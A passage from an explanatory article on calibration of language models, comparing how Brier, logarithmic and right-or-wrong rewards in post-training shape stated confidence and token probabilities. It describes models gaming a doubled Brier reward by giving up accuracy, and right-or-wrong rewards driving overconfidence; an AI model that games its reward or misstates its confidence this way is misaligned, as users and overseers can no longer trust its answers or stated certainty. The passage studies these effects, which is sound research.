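| With Brier score, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The relative loss was greatest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. But the same doubled Brier term barely reduced accuracy on one of the mathematics sets and severely reduced it on the other. A developer who tested the reward on only one dataset could easily miss the problem.

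Tan and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this kind of gaming. The reward must be a proper scoring rule, and at near-zero confidence a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With the doubled Brier term, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so that reward fails the condition. Several rewards meet it, though they don't all penalize overconfidence equally. On the first mathematics set, the right-or-wrong reward produced the most overconfidence, and the single Brier term produced good calibration at nearly the same accuracy.

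This comparison is the best evidence from these experiments that the training objective matters more than post-training itself, because only the reward changed while the starting model, data and algorithm stayed the same. The fine-tuning repair also supports this, since it was post-training and lowered calibration error. However, the evidence on rewards comes only from small models and covers stated confidence, not the probabilities models assign to answer letters.

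### Stated confidence and letter probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports both kinds of calibration for the same six pairs of base and instruct models. Across the six, how much one kind worsened is a poor predictor of how much the other did. For Llama 3.1 70B, post-training and the chat template together raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.05 and the ECE of written percentages by 0.24. For Qwen3-4B, both rose by 0.20.

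In Damani and colleagues' model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities and stated confidence had almost the same ECE on HotpotQA, 0.36 and 0.37. But the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, while stated confidence was at chance, 0.50. After training, the model's token probabilities still held useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. In mathematics the token probabilities were nearly useless too, with an AUROC of 0.52, perhaps because the model had already settled on its answer while reasoning.

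Their main comparison gives token probabilities only for that model, not for the one trained with the Brier score. The formula suggests that the new reward wouldn't repair them. Suppose a question has two possible answers with chances *p* and 1 − *p*, and the model states honest confidence in whichever it gives. The difference in expected reward between the two answers is

$$p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$$

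With the right-or-wrong reward, the difference is *p* − (1 − *p*), which is also 2*p* − 1. The incentive to put all the probability on the more likely answer is therefore exactly as strong as before, no matter how honestly the model states its confidence.

Rescaling the letter probabilities after the model has produced them wouldn't fix its stated confidence, because it can't change a percentage the model writes in a sentence. If OpenAI had also rewarded GPT-4 for stating honest percentages, the right-hand plot would probably have looked much the same. Fitting a temperature to the letter probabilities would have been a more direct way to repair that plot.
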